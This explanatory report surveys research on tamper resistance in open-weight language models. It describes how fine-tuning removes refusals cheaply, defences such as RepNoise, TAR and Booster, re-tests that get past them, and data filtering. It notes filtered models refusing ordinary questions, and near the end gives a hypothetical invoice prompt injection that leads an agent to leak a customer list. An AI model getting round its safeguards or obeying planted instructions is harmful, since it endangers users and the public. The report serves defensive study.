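Zloczower and colleagues retrained four models on harmful examples for three full passes through the data, recorded harmfulness and ability at 21 points, and plotted the two as separate curves instead of reducing the run to one number. Every specially defended copy ended the run more harmful than it had started. Each plot also shows an ordinary copy of the model under the same training. This reference matters because scores from different studies can't be compared directly. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct finished with a harmfulness score of 0.528 under the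 most aggressive of three settings, far below the 0.86 or more that TamperBench found for undefended models of about that size. The two studies used different judges and harmful requests, and TamperBench searched many more settings.

### What retraining costs in time and money

A developer must build in a model's defences before release, but anyone who retrains the model afterwards can continue for as long as they choose. Developers of tamper-resistant models often report that their safeguards survive thousands of retraining steps or more. According to Casper and colleagues, independent testers have generally found that the best safeguards last only several hundred steps, and ordinary safety training has failed within dozens.

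A model whose refusals withstand only a few hundred steps of retraining presents a small obstacle to an attacker. Casper and colleagues estimate that retraining a model that resists thousands of steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from older research on attacks against machine learning that almost no realistic attacker can make 100 attempts at something but not 1,000. Raising resistance from several hundred steps to several thousand would be real technical progress, but it might add only the price of a meal to the attacker's expenses.

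Steps are also a poor measure of the resources retraining requires. A step takes much more computing on a model with 70 billion weights than on one with 1 billion, and it can use few examples or many. Researchers have measured retraining in steps, training tokens, computing power or human effort, so their claims are hard to compare.

Reported costs for large models are higher but still modest. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B in 2023 for less than $200 of computing. The Llama 2 models they retrained refused about 1% of unsafe instructions, while the originals had refused all of them. In an April 2026 safety evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the evaluators' fine-tuning experiment used less than $500 of computing, according to a secondary account, Nexairi Mentis' *What is model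 distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*

These prices don't include the work of collecting harmful examples, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is a serious bottleneck. A search with 40 trials at $20 each would also bring the price to $800, plus the cost of testing each result. But only one person has to pay, since others can download the altered copy.

Refusals can also be weakened without any training, as *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* stresses, so the number of training steps a model withstands isn't enough to show how durable its refusals are.

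### Limits of the measurements

A model is at least as vulnerable as its worst TamperBench score indicates, and may be more so. The benchmark tests nine kinds of change but omits others that Casper and colleagues list as threats to safety, such as merging two models or removing part of one. It covers only small models, apart from the brief checks at 32 and 70 billion weights. *Fool's Gold* (2026) also notes that researchers rarely report whether a model was set to reason before answering in tampering tests, although this setting measurably changes the results.

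Taking the worst of 40 trials also favours extreme scores. Some of the variation between trials reflects real differences between the resulting models, and an attacker can keep the most harmful one. But some of it is scoring noise that would disappear if the same model were tested again, so the true worst score is probably a little lower than the reported one. This could hardly explain scores near 0.9, but it matters when two models differ by a few hundredths.

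The figure of 0.74 also depends on the judge. GPT-4o mini, the judge for TamperBench's main results, gave the harmfully retrained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct an average score of 0.85, while the stricter judge gave them 0.76. For Qwen3-4B, the average fell from 0.76 to 0.62 under the stricter judge. The two judges largely agreed on which models were worse, so comparisons within the study are safer than any single score. Judges can also disagree with people. In earlier tests, the judge that Fraser and colleagues used had an agreement of 0.81 with human raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

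A missing refusal doesn't always mean a harmful answer. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests with both a refusal detector and a safety judge. The two disagreed on 9,653 answers, and in 92% of those the detector found no refusal but the judge rated the answer safe. For example, one of Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama models technically fulfilled a request for hate speech with an essentially harmless reply.

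StrongREJECT reduces this problem by grading the answers, but the judge rates how convincing an answer sounds, and nobody checks whether its instructions would work. The cap on lost ability only partly helps. When scores on TamperBench's main ability test fell, scores on most of its other ability tests usually fell too, but scores on a test of biology research skills did not follow this pattern. A retrained model could stay within the cap and still have become worse at biology, where wrong instructions may be useless.

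Researchers have to test a retrained model's skill at dangerous tasks directly to learn how much real help it could give. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* measured how capable gpt-oss became in biology and cybersecurity after being retrained for that purpose. Such tests could also reveal when a model answers every harmful question but knows too little to give useful answers.

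## Training methods meant to keep safeguards in place

Tamper-resistant training is extra training before release that aims to prevent the removal of safeguards or make it harder. The five models in TamperBench that had received it still became harmful after tampering, but some of the same methods work better against smaller or more careless changes.

Someone who retrains a model for harm wants it to be both harmful and capable, so a defence can try to prevent either. Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen published methods on this basis. Twelve are anchoring methods, which try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three are self-destruction methods, which let the model learn harmful behaviour but make it lose its general ability in the process.

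Self-destruction takes its name from *Self-Destructing Models*, a 2023 paper by Peter Henderson and colleagues. They argued, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), that once people have access to the weights, the protection has to be in the weights and make harmful adaptation take more resources. Despite the title, Zloczower and colleagues class Henderson's own method as anchoring, because it looks for weights from which harmful training makes little progress.

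Almost all of the fifteen methods change the loss, the number that training tries to lower. For a language model, the loss usually measures how badly the model predicts the next token in its examples. Zloczower and colleagues reduce the methods to four formulas, which all build on the same alignment loss:

L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. L_s is the safety loss, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks. An attacker tries to lower the harmful loss L_h, which falls as the model gets better at producing harmful answers.

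### Refusals that survive small changes

The first formula trains the model to keep refusing when something disturbs it:

loss = max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ · L_c(θ)

Here δ is a change to the model, Δ is the set of changes the developer prepares for, and λ sets the extra weight on general ability. "Max" means training always uses the most damaging change in Δ, so a model that still refuses after that change should refuse after any other in the set.

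Vaccine, a method from 2024, changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, during training. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that harmful fine-tuning shifts the activations a model produces for requests it has learned to refuse. At each training step, Vaccine therefore finds the small change to the activations that most weakens the refusals, then trains the model to refuse despite that change.

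The protection covers only changes no larger than those in Δ, so training against pushes of up to size 1 guarantees nothing if retraining produces a shift of size 2. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tested two strengths of Vaccine on a Llama 2 model. After retraining on 10,000 harmful examples, the defended versions scored 0.72 to 0.76 for harmfulness, while the undefended model scored 0.72 to 0.74. The comparison is a little unfair to Vaccine, because its developers intended it for companies that fine-tune models for customers and keep control of the process.

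### Turning harmful representations into noise

The second formula tries to remove the information that harmful answers depend on:

loss = L_align(θ) − β · L_h(θ) + α · R(θ; D_h)

D_h is a set of harmful examples. R measures how much usable structure remains in the model's activations on those examples, and α and β set the weight of each term. Because of the minus sign, training increases the loss on harmful examples, so the model gets worse at predicting harmful answers.

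Rosati and colleagues found that raising the harmful loss alone mostly changed the model's last layers, and that harmful answers soon came back under retraining. Their method, RepNoise, therefore uses R to push the activations for harmful text towards random noise in every layer. If this works, the activations should contain little information that retraining could use to restore harmful answers.

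The defence depended on changing the model's early layers. After the weakest of three attacks, the undefended model scored 0.47 for harmfulness and the fully treated model scored 0.08. A model whose first ten or so layers were left unchanged during the defence training scored 0.73, which was worse than the undefended model.

### Rehearsing the attack

The third formula includes a practice attack:

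loss = L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

SimAttack is a short simulated attack that uses the harmful examples D_h, and θ′ is the weights it produces. R penalizes anything the developer does not want in the attacked model, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Booster simulates an attack of a single step:

loss = f(θ) + λ · [h(θ) − h(θ − α · g/|g|)]

In this version, f is the alignment loss and h is the harmful loss. The gradient g is the direction of weight change that raises h fastest, |g| is its length, and α is the length of the simulated step. The bracketed term is how much one step of harmful training lowers h. If h falls from 3.0 to 2.4, the penalty is 0.6 × λ. A model whose harmful loss falls only to 2.9 has a penalty of 0.1 × λ, so training favours it.

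For a short step, the drop is roughly α × |g|, the step length times the steepness of the slope. Booster therefore favors weights where the slope is gentle. Harmful training that starts there makes slow progress at first, but the slope may get steeper later, and the formula covers only one step.

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, rehearses much longer attacks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used it mainly to keep Llama-3-8B-Instruct from answering questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The training loop works like this:

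1. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues first trained theirs to turn hazardous text into random activations, much as RepNoise does.
2. The developer makes a copy of the current weights and retrains it as an attacker would, for 64 steps.
3. The attacked copy reads hazardous text, and a tamper-resistance loss measures how well it has recovered. This loss is lowest when the copy gives every possible next token the same probability, which means it has no idea what comes next.
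4. The developer calculates which change to the attacked copy's weights would lower that loss, and saves the change as a correction for the original weights. An exact calculation would have to trace the influence of the original weights through all 64 steps. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 with other simulated attacks, the developer averages the corrections.
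6. The developer calculates another correction from harmless text. It counteracts poor predictions and keeps the activations close to those of the starting model.
7. The developer adds the two corrections, updates the original weights, discards the attacked copies and returns to step 2.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds of this loop. For biology, they weighted the correction from the attacks four times as heavily as the one from harmless text.

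The choice of loss in step 3 matters a great deal. Henderson's earlier method maximised the attacker's own loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to raise that loss sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the loss stayed low at later steps. With the loss described above, the defence eventually held through all 64 simulated steps.

### Tying harmful gains to lost ability

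The fourth formula contains no simulated attack:

loss = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

D_c is a set of ordinary tasks, and L_couple is low when getting better at the harmful examples makes the model worse at the ordinary ones. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do this with a method called SEAM:

L_couple = cos(g_h, g_c)

The gradient of the harmful loss is g_h, and the gradient of the ordinary-task loss is g_c. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and training pushes it toward −1. If an attacker takes a small step of size η to lower the harmful loss, the weights move by −η · g_h and the ordinary-task loss changes by about −η · (g_h · g_c). When the gradients are opposed, their dot product is negative, so the ordinary-task loss goes up. SEAM also trains the model to refuse and raises the harmful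 loss before release, so the attacker has to take more of these damaging steps.

SEAM barely affected a Llama 2 model before any attack, lowering its average score on four general tests from 51.6% to 50.8%. Wang and colleagues then retrained the model on kinds of harm that the defence had not covered. Under their most intense setting, harmfulness was 0%, compared with 77.5% without SEAM, but the model's average general score fell to 26.6%, close to guessing on some of the tests.

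In Wang and colleagues' gentlest attack setting, however, the defended model ended with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%. They count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score is above 10% and its general score is above 30%, so by their own rule this attack narrowly succeeded. They also leave open whether someone could design retraining that avoids the trap by preserving general ability. Neither TamperBench nor the continued-training study tested SEAM.

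### Re-tests of RepNoise and TAR

RepNoise and TAR both performed well in their original tests. After retraining on 10,000 harmful examples, a Llama 2 model with RepNoise scored 0.12 or 0.13 for harmfulness, far below the undefended model's score. It did about as well as the original model on general tests, and people could still fine-tune it for harmless tasks. Rosati and colleagues said that stronger retraining or harmful questions from a different collection could defeat it.

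The TAR paper originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and reported tests against 28 attacks. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google, re-tested both defences in 2025. A revised version of the TAR paper, which cites the re-tests, claims resistance to hundreds of steps and reports tests against 26 attacks.

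Qi and Wei's group tested the developers' published models, mostly with the kinds of attack the developers claimed the models could resist. The original RepNoise tests had always presented the training examples in the same order, so the group first made a small change by shuffling them, and ran each attack five times. It also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, with different random seeds.

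| Defence and measure | Original result | Result over five repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise: harmfulness after retraining | 0.08 to 0.13 | At two of three settings, the worst run was almost as harmful as the undefended model |
| TAR: correct answers on hazardous biology after retraining (guessing gives 25%) | About 25% for two attacks and 45% for a third | Above 60% in the best run of each attack |

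The original results fell within the range of the repeated runs, so the developers reported them accurately. But an attacker can try five times and keep the most harmful model. The undefended Llama model scored only about 70% on the biology questions.

Other small changes had similar effects. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used standard program, attacks on both defences became more reliable. They also found that the loss rose sharply during the first few steps of an attack on TAR, probably because very large updates damaged the model. A training schedule that kept those first updates small largely removed the spike, and the hazardous knowledge came back. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss to avoid a defence that acts only at the start of an attack, but TAR seems to have relied on one anyway.

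Averages can also hide a failure. The TAR paper's main results are averages over all its attacks. In the original biology tests, 20 of the 28 attacks were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. In the revised paper, the average hazardous-biology score after an attack is 35.2%, half the undefended model's 70.5%. A defence can reach that average while failing completely against some attacks, and the paper had reported that a LoRA attack largely got through.

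The way test questions are asked and scored can also give misleading results. The first published TAR model for biology scored about 25% on questions about hazardous material, so it appeared to have no knowledge of the subject. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it got more than 45% right without any retraining. A second version fixed this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

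The absolute harmfulness scores in the RepNoise tests are hard to interpret. Rosati and colleagues included a network with random weights as a control. It could not write at all before training, but after 10,000 harmful examples it scored between 0.82 and 0.86, higher than the retrained Llama model. The classifier evidently gave high scores to text that resembled the training answers, whether or not it would have helped anyone. The defense's failures still count, since the defended and undefended models went through the same test.

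RepNoise and TAR both aim to remove harmful information, and the re-tests suggest that they mostly hide it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered much of its hazardous biology after training on text that its developers had specifically meant it to remember. Neither data set should have taught the missing material, so it must still have been in the weights. (A developer can instead leave the material out of the training data from the start.)

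The result for harmless examples also matters to the clinic, because a defence that fails after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples offers little protection against accidentally weakening a model's safeguards. Rosati and colleagues had reported that RepNoise could withstand this kind of fine-tuning, so here too a re-test contradicted the original finding.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker uses no clever changes and just keeps training. They applied six defences to four models of 7 or 8 billion weights and retrained each combination at three levels of intensity, for 72 defended runs in all. Vaccine, VAA and a third method prepare the model for small disturbances. VAA concentrates on the refusals that a model forgets most easily, and the third method unlearns harmful answers while disturbing the weights. The fourth defence was Booster,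 and the last two, CTRAP and SDD, were self-destruction methods. CTRAP trains the model to produce a meaningless error token after a simulated attack, and SDD trains it to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text.

All 72 models were more harmful after retraining than at release, with the harmfulness score rising by 0.372 on average. Under the most intense retraining of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the undefended model's 0.528. In most defended models, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended models.

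Results for the other models were less uniform, as these four runs at the highest intensity show.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B-chat | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

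Vaccine on Llama 2 had the worst outcome for a defender, because the attacker got a more harmful and more capable model. With VAA on Qwen3, the attacker got a fairly harmful model that had lost almost half its general ability.

VAA on Zephyr is the clearest exception. It kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, at all three levels of intensity. But the defence greatly reduced the model's general ability, which started at 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr model. The low harmfulness scores may partly reflect a weaker model writing less useful answers. The runs also stopped after three passes, so the defence might have failed with more training.

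The count of 72 out of 72 is less decisive than it sounds, because it includes a run in which harmfulness rose by only 0.022, which would make little practical difference. The average rise of 0.372 compares each defended model with its own starting point, so it doesn't show how much harm the defences prevented. Each run used only one random seed. The study included no method that turns harmful information into noise, so the evidence against RepNoise comes from other tests.

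### Defended models in TamperBench

The continued-training study used fixed settings, while Hossain and colleagues let the attacker search for the most damaging ones. Only two of their five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved on the undefended model.

The TAR version had the lowest worst-case harmfulness score, 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But before any attack, it scored only about 18% on the general-ability test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Guessing would earn 10%, so the defence had removed most of the model's above-chance score. A model this weak would probably also write less convincing harmful answers, which could account for some of the reduction in harmfulness.

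The other partial success, a method called CRL, trains the model to represent harmful and harmless requests distinctly. It gave almost no protection against deliberate retraining, with a worst-case score of 0.87. After harmless fine-tuning, however, the CRL model's average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. General ability stayed at about 0.45. CRL would have been a better choice than TAR for the clinic, which doesn't want to corrupt its model.

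Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the settings recommended in the original papers. With four of them, including Booster and SDD, average harmfulness after deliberate retraining was at most 0.04 higher or lower than without the defence on the two chat models. Two others, including a variant of Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' general ability scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, below the level of guessing, and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

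### What a delay is worth

Some developers of these defences claim only to make harmful retraining harder, not impossible. Rosati and colleagues consider a defence successful if an attacker needs more training steps than their budget allows. Tamirisa and colleagues do not try to stop attackers willing to spend a large share of the original training cost, because they could build an unprotected model from scratch. Huang and colleagues, who knew of the first re-tests, argue that work on pre-release defences should continue even though attackers may find ways around them.

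Qi and colleagues partly agree. They compare a limited defence to a safe rated TL-15, which means it can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time, and the researchers would like developers to describe their defences the same way.

A safe that resists attack for fifteen minutes is useful because a guard or the police may arrive in that time, but nobody will interrupt a person who is retraining a downloaded model at home. A delay can still deter people with little money or patience. However, retraining is so cheap that a defence would have to make it many times more expensive to stop a determined attacker.

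A limited defence makes more sense against a limited threat. Huang and colleagues designed Booster for a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' data, which may include harmful examples. TamperBench's main attacks are far more severe, so Hossain and colleagues added a weak attack that runs for at most 64 training steps on data with only 2% harmful examples. The clinic's data would have the same mixture if 40 of its 2,000 examples were harmful.

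Hossain and colleagues adjusted Booster's settings to protect against this weak attack. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The team then retrained the defended model at full strength, entirely on harmful examples. Booster no longer helped, and every defended model in this experiment scored 0.82 or more, whatever its defence settings.

Even the success against the weak attack depended on favourable conditions, because a developer could adjust the settings this way only by guessing correctly how people would later change the model. The adjustment also helped much less on the raw version of Llama-3-8B, lowering harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.41. On the chat version, even the improved settings reduced general ability by 8 percentage points, a loss that would affect every user whether or not anyone attacked their copy.

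## Removing dangerous material from the training data

A model that refuses a question about hazardous biology may still contain the knowledge needed to answer it. Refusal training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge, so anyone who wants the answer only has to reverse that change. Even RepNoise and TAR, which were meant to remove the knowledge itself, seem mostly to have hidden it. Data filtering keeps hazardous material out of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, so the model never learns it. Adding the missing knowledge later requires suitable text and should take far more training than undoing refusal training.

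### Screening the documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens in two phases. The first phase used roughly 410 million English web documents. The second was a tenth as long as the first and mixed more web text with instructions, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers.

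The filter's target was dual-use biology, meaning research that could help with both medicine and weapons. The full version works in three steps:

1. A large language model goes through 15,231 papers on the target subject and lists technical terms that seldom appear in general text. After pruning, 6,178 terms remain.
2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the web text, go straight into the training set.
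3. A classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, checks the rest passage by passage. If it puts the chance that any passage belongs to the target subject above 1.05%, the whole document goes.

The word search takes little computing, and it means the classifier can skip most of the text. The full process added 0.83% to the computing needed to train the model. Larger models used about two thirds of that to prepare examples for the classifier, a step a developer need not repeat for every new model. Using the classifier only in the second phase lowered the figure to 0.61%.

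This caution means that the word search flags a lot of harmless text. Its list of terms includes some as ordinary as "bioinformatics". On a set of labelled documents, the search caught 98% of those on the target subject, but 56% of everything it flagged was harmless. That share was probably much higher on the real web, where the target subject is rarer. The word search alone removed 8.42% of web documents. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this to 0.94% by adding the classifier and discarding only documents it scored as more likely than not to be on the subject.

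### What the filtered models knew

The main comparison is between two filters. The stronger one discards every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. The weaker one does the same to the web text in the first phase but uses the classifier in the second phase.

| Result | No filter | Stronger filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-phase documents removed | 0% | 8.42% | 8.42% |
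| Second-phase documents removed | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Dual-use biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dual-use biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

O'Brien and colleagues used two biology tests because models can do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. Guessing gives 25% on both tests, but always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of the first. The team therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. In the second test, the model rates each possible answer separately and cannot compare them.

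With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice they scored 9 or 10 points above guessing, so filtering removed at most half of the unfiltered model's advantage. The unfiltered model itself scored below Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a popular model of similar size, which got 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a model, and a model trained on far more text might learn more from the material the filter misses.

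Filtering didn't clearly reduce general ability. The weaker filter's higher average comes mostly from one test, which involves predicting the last word of a passage, so it is not good evidence that filtering helps. An average can also hide a loss in one subject. The clinic might not care how well its model predicts last words, but it would care if the model had become worse at infectious diseases.

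### Retraining a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues tested how hard the filter was to undo by training the filtered models on the subject it had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They compared the filter with circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. They tested circuit breaking both alone and combined with training against simulated attacks on those activations. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with existing defences added after pretraining.

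*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10,000 steps of retraining are needed to recover the performance lost to filtering, so the filter is no longer intact at that point. The paper estimates that one such run would cost about $50 in computing, and less than $100 in any case, for someone who already has suitable text.

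That condition may matter more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology collection they used is part of a set of training texts and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. That sum also covers other subjects and expert-written questions, so it overstates the price of the text alone. They suggest that good training text might still cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help, but acknowledge that nobody knows how good it would have to be.

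Filtering withstood accidental damage better than circuit breaking did. When the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the filtered models gained no dual-use biology knowledge, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The clinic could therefore train a filtered model on its consultation notes with little risk of restoring the missing knowledge, unless the notes contain it. The model's refusals could still weaken, because filtering does not protect them.

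### Finer filters and larger models

A long news article may contain one paragraph of medical detail, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard the entire article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep related knowledge of biology. One version of their method leaves the medical tokens in the text but does not train the model to predict them, and the other replaces them with a blank placeholder.

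At the largest model size, 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model could have learned to predict medical text as well as the placeholder version with one seven-thousandth of the training computation. To match the model trained with whole documents filtered out, it would have needed about one-thirtieth. Both gaps grew with model size.

The advantage under retraining was much smaller. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with one that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Restoring a model to the unfiltered level took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after unlearning, and 13 times as many after the placeholder version. The 1.5-fold advantage for document filtering is far smaller than the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found.

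*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added a second measure to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step made the models worse at predicting some of the medical documents the filter had removed. The table shows how much medical text it then took to bring models with about 1 billion weights back to the level of unfiltered models.

| Method | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
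| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the retraining needed by 20, to 2.09 million tokens, but that is still only about 0.01% of what the model had trained on. The filter also made models of every size tested worse at biology questions, while their performance in other subjects hardly changed.

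These amounts are also far below the 305 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, but Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models and a different measure of recovery. They counted the tokens a model needed to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, and a model may reach that level partly by learning how such papers are written. *Deep Ignorance* tested models with questions about facts, which probably take longer to learn.

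O'Brien and colleagues also tried to supplement filtering by mixing documents full of false biology into the second phase of training, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. The documents gave no convincing extra protection and often raised scores on the biology tests. The team suspects that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

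Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models, which learn from protein sequences rather than text. They removed virus proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an unfiltered one on virus proteins, with almost no loss on other proteins. But retraining the largest model on the removed data restored its ability on virus proteins for $47 to $79 of computing. That data is mostly public, so protein models get little of the protection that a shortage of suitable text might give language models.

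Recovery was harder in larger models, which is encouraging. Maiwald and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of language models with up to 5 billion weights in which filtering again had more effect on larger ones. But gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

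### Behaviour, overlap and missing details

Filtering works best on knowledge that a model can get only from a fairly small set of documents. It works less well on behaviors such as rudeness, because a model can put together an insult from words it learned in harmless text. A model can also comply with a harmful request without having seen anyone else do so.

O'Brien and colleagues checked this on a model with 1.7 billion weights that another group had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. Compared with an unfiltered version, it resisted harmful retraining only slightly better and was considerably easier to mislead with a prompt containing examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. The team suspects that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, but does not need to know dangerous facts to avoid revealing them.

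A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The placeholder version refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and did not start refusing ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Developers who want both filtering and refusals therefore have a reason to prefer the finer filter.

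Filtering a whole field is more promising than filtering a narrow topic within it. Casper and colleagues report that removing niche scientific topics has not produced durable safeguards. They also report that OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, even though OpenAI had a strong interest in making it work. It is hard to tell what went wrong because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing they used to do it. Success in one laboratory's 6.9-billion-weight models doesn't mean that a filter mentioned in another developer's documentation will have much effect.

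Some developers do not yet filter training data for dangerous subjects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content from the pretraining text and leaves filters for specific harms to future work. An owner who reads only that a model's training data was "filtered" can't tell whether dangerous biology material was removed.

Filtering is harder in cybersecurity because a description of a software flaw helps both the person fixing it and the person exploiting it. A filter strict enough to hinder attackers would also make the model a poor assistant for defenders. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are so closely tied to useful ones.

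*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead keeps the dangerous knowledge in the model and trains the model to use it only when a special marker appears at the start of its answer, and to refuse otherwise. The software that runs the model writes the marker, and a user who pastes it into a prompt still gets a refusal. This could suit a company that serves many customers. But the owner of a self-hosted model controls that software and can insert the marker, so the method does not restrict the owner.

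### When the model can look things up

A model can use a fact it has never learned if the fact is in its prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from abstracts of papers on dual-use biology. They asked each question once on its own and once with the abstract attached. The filtered models did well when the abstract was attached.

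Filtering the training data gives weaker protection when the model runs as an agent, because an agent with web access can fetch what the filter removed. An office agent set up to add up invoices could use its search tool to retrieve a paper on a forbidden subject and explain it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search engine could find the paper too, so the model may add little. That is a fair reply when the answer is a single sentence in an abstract, but it is less reassuring when an agent can collect many documents and work through them, which their questions did not test.

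Retrieved text can weaken refusals as well. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) cites evidence that models refuse less often once they can retrieve documents, even if nobody has tampered with the documents or the prompt. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared answers given with different kinds of documents, and models behaved most safely when the documents were harmless and irrelevant, so the added length alone doesn't seem to be the reason. Documents without the requested information had mixed effects, sometimes leading to more unsafe answers than no documents at all.

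Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best result against retrieval. Filtering doesn't protect against hazardous text supplied in the prompt, but circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes such text. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering the biology questions correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. They were also harder to mislead with examples in a prompt.

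When O'Brien and colleagues attacked both defences together, by first retraining the models and then supplying the abstracts, every model they tested answered the questions.

Rathi and Radford still see one advantage in filtering. A model that has to learn an unfamiliar subject from retrieved documents will probably need to reason about it at length, which gives a monitoring program more text to spot the problem in. On a self-hosted system, that helps only if the owner runs such a program.

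## Filters, permissions and sandboxes outside the model

An owner who can't rely on a model's refusals can put filters, permissions and a sandbox around the model instead. Fine-tuning the model doesn't change them. But they are programs and settings on the owner's machine, so they last only as long as the owner keeps them on.

How much that matters depends on whom a control protects. At the small firm with the invoice agent, the agent might delete the wrong folder by mistake, or a supplier might hide a line in an invoice that tells the agent to send over the customer list. The owner has good reason to keep controls running against both. But if the owner uses the agent to write fake invoices, the same controls don't protect the victims, because only the owner could enforce them.

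In a larger organisation, the administrator and the users are different people, so a control can restrict the users even though the administrator could remove it. The public's protection still depends on the administrator's intentions.

### Prompts, templates and guard models

If the firm's system prompt limits email to people in the address book, that rule depends entirely on the model's trained tendency to rank the owner's instructions above text from a tool. Further training could presumably weaken this tendency, as it weakens refusals.

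MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, lists web search results, messages and third-party skills (add-ons that teach an agent new tasks) as ways to get hostile instructions into OpenClaw. Its recommended defences include content filters and limits on which tools the agent can use while it handles untrusted data. OpenClaw's own *Security trust model* advises owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to "assume the model can be manipulated".

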